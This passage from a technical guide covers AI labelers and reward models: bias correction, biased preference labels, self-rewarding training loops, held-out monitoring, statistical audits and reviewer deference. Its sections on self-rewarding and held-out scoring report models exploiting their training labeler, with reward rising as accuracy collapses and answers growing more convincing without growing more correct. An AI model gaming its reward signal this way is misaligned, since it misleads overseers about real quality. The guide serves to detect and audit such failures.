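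Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful fix from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true rewards of those answers are known. In their proof, the same corrected reward model leads to all three outcomes, depending on the starting model, while every score on the fixed set stays the same. The outcome depends on the answers the model writes after training, which the fixed set may not contain.

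They found this problem in a published correction for length bias. With all prompts pooled, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers on one benchmark, and all five favoured longer ones on another. They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted.

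The corrected loss is less vulnerable to this than a length penalty because it corrects every difference between the AI and human labels instead of one specific difference. But both methods measure the bias on a fixed set of pairs.

### Biases that come with better answers

Human labels can't correct a bias that people's own choices reinforce. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case by fine-tuning a Qwen model so that, for prompts containing "can you", its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor answers didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% to 1.3%.

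A preference label records which answer won but not why. Training on these labels raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%. Choosing the best of 16 answers with four independent reward models also raised this share, although all four scored answers without the word higher when the content was otherwise similar. The share rose because the better answers mentioned "AI" more often. Other biases, including brand promotion and sexist claims, spread in the same way.

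Reward models designed to resist such shortcuts gave a poor trade-off between bias and quality. Two of them held the share of biased answers to 59% and 67%, but the models trained with them won only 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model. With a third, the share of biased answers reached 100% and the trained model won over 90%. Repeatedly collecting new labels and retraining the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality also improved less.

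Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and bias deliberately, and it is unclear how often such a strong link arises naturally. But even a weak link raised the share of biased answers from 11% to 33% when choosing the best of 16. In another test, the bias grew when only 5% of the training pairs contained it, but not when biased and unbiased answers were about equally good. This suggests using some human labels on pairs of similar quality that differ mainly in the suspected feature, since these can separate the feature from quality.

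### Models that reward themselves

The risk is greatest when a model supplies its own labels. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a model's preference for its own outputs grows during self-rewarding training. Newer experiments show a related problem with wrong answers.

In a common form of self-rewarding, a model answers a question several times and rewards the answers that match the majority. Suppose five of eight answers give the same wrong result, two are right and one gives a different wrong result. The method rewards the five but not the two right answers, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong. If the five had been right, every reward would have been correct. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the more strongly a model believes a wrong answer, the more of its rewards are wrong. In controlled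 tests with a fixed amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones.

This explains why self-rewarding can work at first and fail later. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case in which only 37% of majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the wrong answers varied so much that few matched the majority. That training raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 12.9 to 40.2. In another case, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

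Tan and colleagues pooled the answers of several models to compute rewards. This improved results by 6.2% over the best single-model method and came within 3.6% of training with known answers. Pooling helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems using their own judgments of whether an answer was right, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the models accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Labelers from the Llama and Gemma families accepted many of the same mistakes, and a strict panel of three families still accepted 55% of them.

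The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Self-rewarding is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model does badly, which are also where it most needs training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that training loops with no outside information degrade, but that nobody has established how little they need.

### Tracking held-out scores during training

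A rising training reward can mean either that the model is improving or that it is exploiting the labeler. To tell which, a developer can save the model at regular intervals and score its newest answers with a labeler not used in training. This labeler should come from a different model family than both the training labeler and the model being trained, to avoid preference leakage. People should also judge a smaller random sample of the same answers.

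| Training labeler's score | Held-out labeler's score | Human score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Real improvement, though a bias may be growing with it |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | The model is exploiting the training labeler |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | The two labelers share a mistake |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Rises | The held-out labeler is biased or too weak |

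In one of Xia and colleagues' comparisons, a held-out labeler revealed a gap that a labeler used in training did not. With 30% trusted labels, Claude Haiku, which had supplied those labels, scored their second method and a simple mix about the same (68.2% and 67.9%). GPT-6 Luna, which had no role in training, scored the second method more than 5 points lower than the mix.

Zhou's experiment needed an exact answer check to find the mistakes, because labelers from other families made the same mistakes. People could also have found them with very few labels. With a pass rate of 94% and a true accuracy of 20%, at least 79% of the passed answers must be wrong, so checking 20 of them would have turned up about 16 mistakes. Smaller problems take more checking. For example, the earlier calculation for a 10-point difference required about 315 prompts.

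Overall scores can miss a bias that develops as answers improve. In Hahm and colleagues' runs, the win rate and the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose together. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend also tracking correctness, length, expressed confidence and flattery in the model's own answers, and repeating the test with at least two different starting models. Changes in features that aren't tracked could still go unnoticed.

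For this tracking, having an AI score 500 answers at each of 20 points in training would cost about 80 cents at the price Plesner and colleagues gave for GPT oss 20B. But if the developer uses the held-out scores to choose which version to keep, the chosen version may be the one that best fits the held-out labeler's preferences, so the final evaluation needs a different labeler or a fresh set of human labels.

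When the scores diverge, the developer can return to the last model version on which the scores agreed and have people label some of the newer answers. The old correction may no longer fit, because it is based on the labeler's mistakes on answers the model no longer writes. Reweighting the old human-labeled pairs helps only if some of them resemble the new answers.

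## Auditing AI labels over time

A human check of an AI labeler applies to one version of the labeler, one set of instructions and one mix of outputs. If any of these changes, the measured error rate and any correction based on it may be out of date. An audit repeats the check on a sample of recent labels.

### Why one validation expires

A provider can replace the model behind a product name, and a developer can switch to a cheaper labeler. Even two labelers that agree equally well with people can give different scores, as Gemma 4 31B and GPT-4.1 did on HealthBench.

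The candidate models change too. A labeler that is accurate on today's models can fail on a new one, particularly a related model that makes the same mistakes as the labeler.

Training a model can raise the labeler's error rate even when the labeler stays the same. Suppose a labeler is wrong on 2% of short answers and 20% of long ones. If 10% of the model's answers are long, the labeler's error rate is 3.8%. If training raises the share of long answers to 60%, the error rate rises to 12.8%.

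These events should trigger a new audit:

| Event | What people should review |
|---|---|
| The labeler's version, prompt, settings or answer parser changes | Items on which the old and new set-ups disagree |
| A new candidate joins the comparison | A random sample of its answers |
| Prompts come from a new source, language or subject | A random sample from the new group |
| Training shifts the pass rate, length or format of answers | A random sample of the newest answers |
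| The labelling guidelines change | Part of the old reference set, under the new guidelines |
| A held-out labeler's scores diverge, or users report wrong labels | The suspect items, then a random sample |
| A fixed period passes, such as a month | A random sample of recent labels |

The check in the first row needs few human labels. If two versions of a labeler give the same yes-or-no verdict on an item, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 400 of 10,000 stored items. People judge a random 100 of those 400, and the new version is right on 40. Its accuracy is then an estimated 0.8 percentage points lower (4% × (60% − 40%)), with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. A random 100 of all the items would contain only about four disagreements. This check measures only the change in accuracy, so it doesn't detect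 mistakes that both versions make.

Hosted models can change without notice. Rerunning the labeler on the same few hundred items every week costs little, and an unusual number of changed labels is a reason to investigate.

An audit also depends on good records. For each label, the developer should store:

- the labeler's exact version, prompt, settings and date
- its full reply, as well as the score that software extracted from it
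- any separate scores that went into the final one
- the candidate's version and the order of the answers
- the item's chance of selection for review, and each reviewer's first verdict

Full replies help auditors recognize when an apparent labeling error is a software fault. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how accurately models estimate their own limits, one researcher checked 420 automatic labels and disagreed with 42. In 40 of those cases, software had failed to extract the model's answer correctly. Of the other two, one was ambiguous and one was a labeling error.

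### Running an audit

An audit has four steps:

1. Decide whether to estimate an error rate, detect a rise or find failures.
2. Draw a sample that suits the question. An estimate needs a random sample of all the labels in use, and detecting a rise needs such samples at regular intervals. To find failures, reviewers should search where errors are most likely.
3. Have people judge each item without seeing the AI verdict, under the same protocol as the reference set.
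4. Compare the result with thresholds fixed before the review, and act on it.

Suppose people review 300 random labels and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For any sample of n labels without errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. A few errors raise the limit quickly:

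| Errors in 300 random labels | Error rate in the sample | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

The limit applies only to the labels as a whole. If 30 of the 300 concern the labeler's own model and contain no errors, the error rate of labels for that model could still be almost 10%.

Passes and failures also need separate error rates. For *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents whose tools fail silently, three people judged each of 100 agent runs blind. The AI labeler's verdict on whether the agent had succeeded matched the majority's on 76 runs. The published figures imply that 67 of its 69 passes were right but 22 of its 31 failures were wrong. An audit of passes alone would have found a 3% error rate and missed that the labeler understated the success rate by 20 points.

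Audit thresholds should allow for chance variation in the sample. Suppose a developer can accept an error rate of 2% but not 5%. A workable rule is to act if 300 randomly sampled labels contain 10 or more errors. This rule gives a false alarm about 8% of the time if the true rate is 2%, and misses the problem about 7% of the time if the true rate is 5%.

When the error rate in an audit crosses the threshold, the developer should stop using the new labels for training or rankings and have people look for a pattern in the errors. If the errors cluster in one group, people can label that group while the AI labels the rest. If they don't, the developer needs a new correction or a new labeler. Severe errors, such as approving a dangerous drug dose, need a stricter rule, because an error rate counts every mistake equally.

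### Random audits and audits of disagreements

Human auditors often save time by reviewing only the items on which labelers disagree, where errors are more frequent. In Kohli's study of nine labelers, the majority verdict was wrong on about 37% of disputed items, compared with 9.1% of unanimous items and about 28% of all items.

An audit that covers only disagreements misses the errors on which all the labelers agree. In a set of 1,000 items like Kohli's, people could correct every disputed item and still leave 29 wrong labels. Checking a small random sample of unanimous items can reveal the problem. If 9.1% of those items are wrong, a sample of 32 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.909³²) of containing at least one error. Measuring how common such errors are takes a larger sample, because 32 items would contain only about three errors.

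Errors that labelers share can be especially harmful in training because they tend to follow a pattern. On the sentence pairs that all nine models got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were false "contradiction" labels, although contradiction was the right answer for only 16.5% of all pairs. A model trained on such labels could learn to label too many pairs as contradictions.

Disagreement between labelers is also a poor guide to which items humans should label when the aim is to estimate an average. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing items in a simulation with three labelers. Favouring items on which the labelers disagreed took markedly more human labels than random selection to reach the same precision, while favouring items on which they were undecided did about as well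 as it.

The paper's own rule sets each item's chance of human review in proportion to how unpredictable the human verdict remains once the AI scores are known. It needed 10.4% fewer human labels than random selection to reach an interval 6 points wide. Disagreement among labelers is an unreliable sign of this unpredictability, because labelers can agree on an item that divides people. They can also disagree on an item whose human label is easy to predict, for example when one of them is always wrong on that topic.

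A mixed sample suits most audits. A developer with time for 300 reviews could pick 200 disputed and 100 unanimous items at random, then weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all labels. This finds many errors and still gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate.

### Checking the results repeatedly

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, but only if the auditor calculates it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor who adds labels and recalculates the interval every week has a new chance of error each time. Testing a growing sample at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives a false alarm about 14% of the time, and with 20 batches this rises to about 25%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that an auditor who keeps testing indefinitely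 is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

Anytime-valid methods produce a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value, so the auditor can check the results after each label and stop at any point.

Such a test can treat the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the labeler's error rate is above 2%, using 5% as the alternative. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. Each correct label multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. If the true rate is 2% or less, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence at the usual 5% level that the error rate is above 2%, however often the auditor looked. Reaching it takes about 200 labels on average if the true rate is 5%, and about 50 if it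 is 10%.

This test is slow to detect a late rise in the error rate. After 300 labels with a 2% error rate, the stake has shrunk to about 3 cents, so detecting a later rise to 5% takes about twice as long. One solution is to divide the dollar among many possible starting points, so that part of it is still untouched when the labeler gets worse. Zhou and colleagues do this when an auditor needs time to find a weak spot.

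Gao and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, estimating how often DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the same answer as people. It did so about 62% of the time. Three cheaper models also judged every comparison, and the method used their judgments to choose which human votes to reveal and to make the estimate more precise. The method needed about 870 human labels on average to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best rival method, which gave the same freedom to stop collecting labels, needed about 1,100.

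That freedom requires a wider interval or more human labels. By the usual formula for a fixed sample, about 362 human labels would give an interval of the same width without any AI labels, if the auditor looked only once. In the simulation, where people reviewed about a fifth of 10,000 items, Gao and colleagues' anytime-valid interval was 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 points for a single planned look. Narrowing it to 3.4 points would take about 2.5 times as many human labels.

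Planning a few looks at the data is a compromise that takes fewer labels than anytime-valid methods. An auditor who plans five looks can use a 99% interval at each, which keeps the total chance of error at or below 5%. These intervals are 31% wider than 95% intervals, so the same precision takes about 1.7 times as many labels. A single planned look is best for a one-off report. Anytime-valid methods make sense when people monitor a labeler continuously or want to stop as soon as they find a problem.

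Gao and colleagues' guarantee requires random selection with known probabilities, human labels without errors and a stable population of items. It doesn't require accurate labelers. In another simulation, all three labelers failed on the same 8% of items, and the intervals still contained the true value as often as intended.

The last condition fails when a labeler drifts. If the error rate is 2% in the first 900 reviewed labels and 10% in the next 100, the running average is only 2.8%. The auditor should therefore start a new estimate after each trigger event and report the most recent period separately.

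### Searching for the weakest group

An adaptive audit uses each result to decide what to review next. It finds failures quickly, but its error rate doesn't measure average performance, because the auditor looks for hard cases. Zhou and colleagues show that such a sample can instead test whether any group that makes up at least 5% of cases falls below a chosen level of accuracy. If every group meets the standard, betting that one falls below it has no expected gain, so the auditor can choose groups freely.

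They tested this on an AI system that reads clinical notes and records 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems and substance use. The system agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 labels, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% by category. With 81 notes per category, if the true accuracy were 88% in every category, chance alone would produce results between about 80% and 95%. The weakest category therefore had a real problem, which the overall figure doesn't show.

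The researchers set the required accuracy at 83%. Their automatic auditor had no access to the categories. After each new human label, it retrained a model that predicted accuracy from the text, then drew the next case from the group with the lowest predicted accuracy. It learned to sample the less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

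An auditor can confirm a large failure with few cases. Suppose the auditor already suspects the 58% category and bets that its labels are correct 58% of the time rather than the required 83%. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.42/0.17, or 2.47, and each correct label multiplies it by 0.58/0.83, or 0.70. Seven errors in 16 cases would turn $1 into about $22, enough to conclude that the category fails. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation with science questions, an auditor that knew the weak group in advance needed as few as 15 to 25 cases.

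Passing an audit takes longer than failing one. The auditor has to decide in advance how much to search, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before that search is finished. Even then, a pass means only that this auditor didn't find a failure. In the simulation, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that were designed to do poorly on one group. A report of a successful audit should therefore describe how the auditor searched.

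### When reviewers defer to the AI

All of these methods depend on people noticing the labeler's errors. People who see an automated verdict often accept it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

In the earlier experiment on tagging quotes, all five annotators chose 38% of GPT-4's tags when the interface had already highlighted them, compared with 8% when annotators saw no suggestions. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this effect. Schroeder and colleagues also found that annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and did about as well as the others on questions that tested their understanding of the task. Ordinary attention checks may therefore miss deference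 to AI suggestions.

A reviewer who gives a verdict before seeing the AI's can still change it afterwards. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students each judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, before and after seeing the AI's verdict. The AI was right on 70% of the images, according to the public dataset's labels. Students changed 243 of their 2,550 verdicts, 184 from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, so the AI seemed to help.

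But the AI had been trained on labels from the same dataset. A radiologist and two radiology residents regraded the 50 images and found 23 too ambiguous to label. On the other 27, the AI's verdict led to 61 helpful changes and 40 harmful ones, a much smaller benefit. Most of the original gain came from the ambiguous images, where the AI had moved students towards the dataset's labels. If an audit's reference labels share the labeler's errors, people who defer to the labeler can appear more accurate than they are. The new labels are also uncertain, because the three graders often disagreed before they discussed the images. Experts might also respond to the AI differently from students.

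The safest design is to save each reviewer's first verdict before revealing the AI's. Comparing the first verdicts with the AI's gives the error rate, and discussing disagreements afterwards can help explain them. In *PremiseCheck* (2026), which tests fact-checking of peer reviews, for example, two researchers labeled 178 review comments that GPT-5.5 had also labeled. They did not see its labels, and each worked in a different random order.

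Developers can measure how well reviewers catch errors by mixing in items that the AI labeled wrongly and whose correct answers are already known. If a reviewer catches 80% of these and finds no errors in 300 random labels, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/(300 × 0.8), or 1.25%, instead of the 1% it would be if the reviewer caught every error. The known errors need to be about as hard to notice as the errors reviewers are looking for.

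Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose an AI labeler is wrong on 1% of yes-or-no items and a reviewer on 2%, independently of each other. They will disagree on about 3% of items, and the reviewer will be wrong in about two-thirds of those cases. A second reviewer should judge the disputed items before the developer counts them as AI errors. Some undisputed items should be mixed in, so that the second reviewer can't assume every item is disputed.

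### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is a public training dataset in which GPT-4 scored and critiqued other models' answers. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found faulty scores in it by sorting the preferred answers by score and reading those at the top. Some had a score of 10, the highest possible, but a highly negative critique.

A quick investigation found hundreds of answers with a perfect score beside a harsh critique, and Argilla later narrowed its search to about 2,000 problematic examples. The mismatch suggests an error in how software recorded or processed the scores, rather than that GPT-4 judged bad answers to be good. It also appeared in the preference data for Zephyr, an open chatbot. Argilla reported the bug to the dataset's creators and to Zephyr's developers.

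The reviewers were searching for failures, so they had good reason to look at the AI's scores and critiques. Reading the top-scoring answers exposed the fault quickly, but it couldn't show how common bad labels were in the whole dataset. Measuring that would have required a blind review of a random sample.

UltraFeedback also stored GPT-4's ratings of separate qualities, so Argilla could use them to choose the preferred answers again and train its own model, Notus, on the result. *Helpful or Safe?* describes a widely used version of the dataset that reduces the ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following to one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt. A developer who keeps only those choices can't check them against the ratings, so the original data is worth storing with them.
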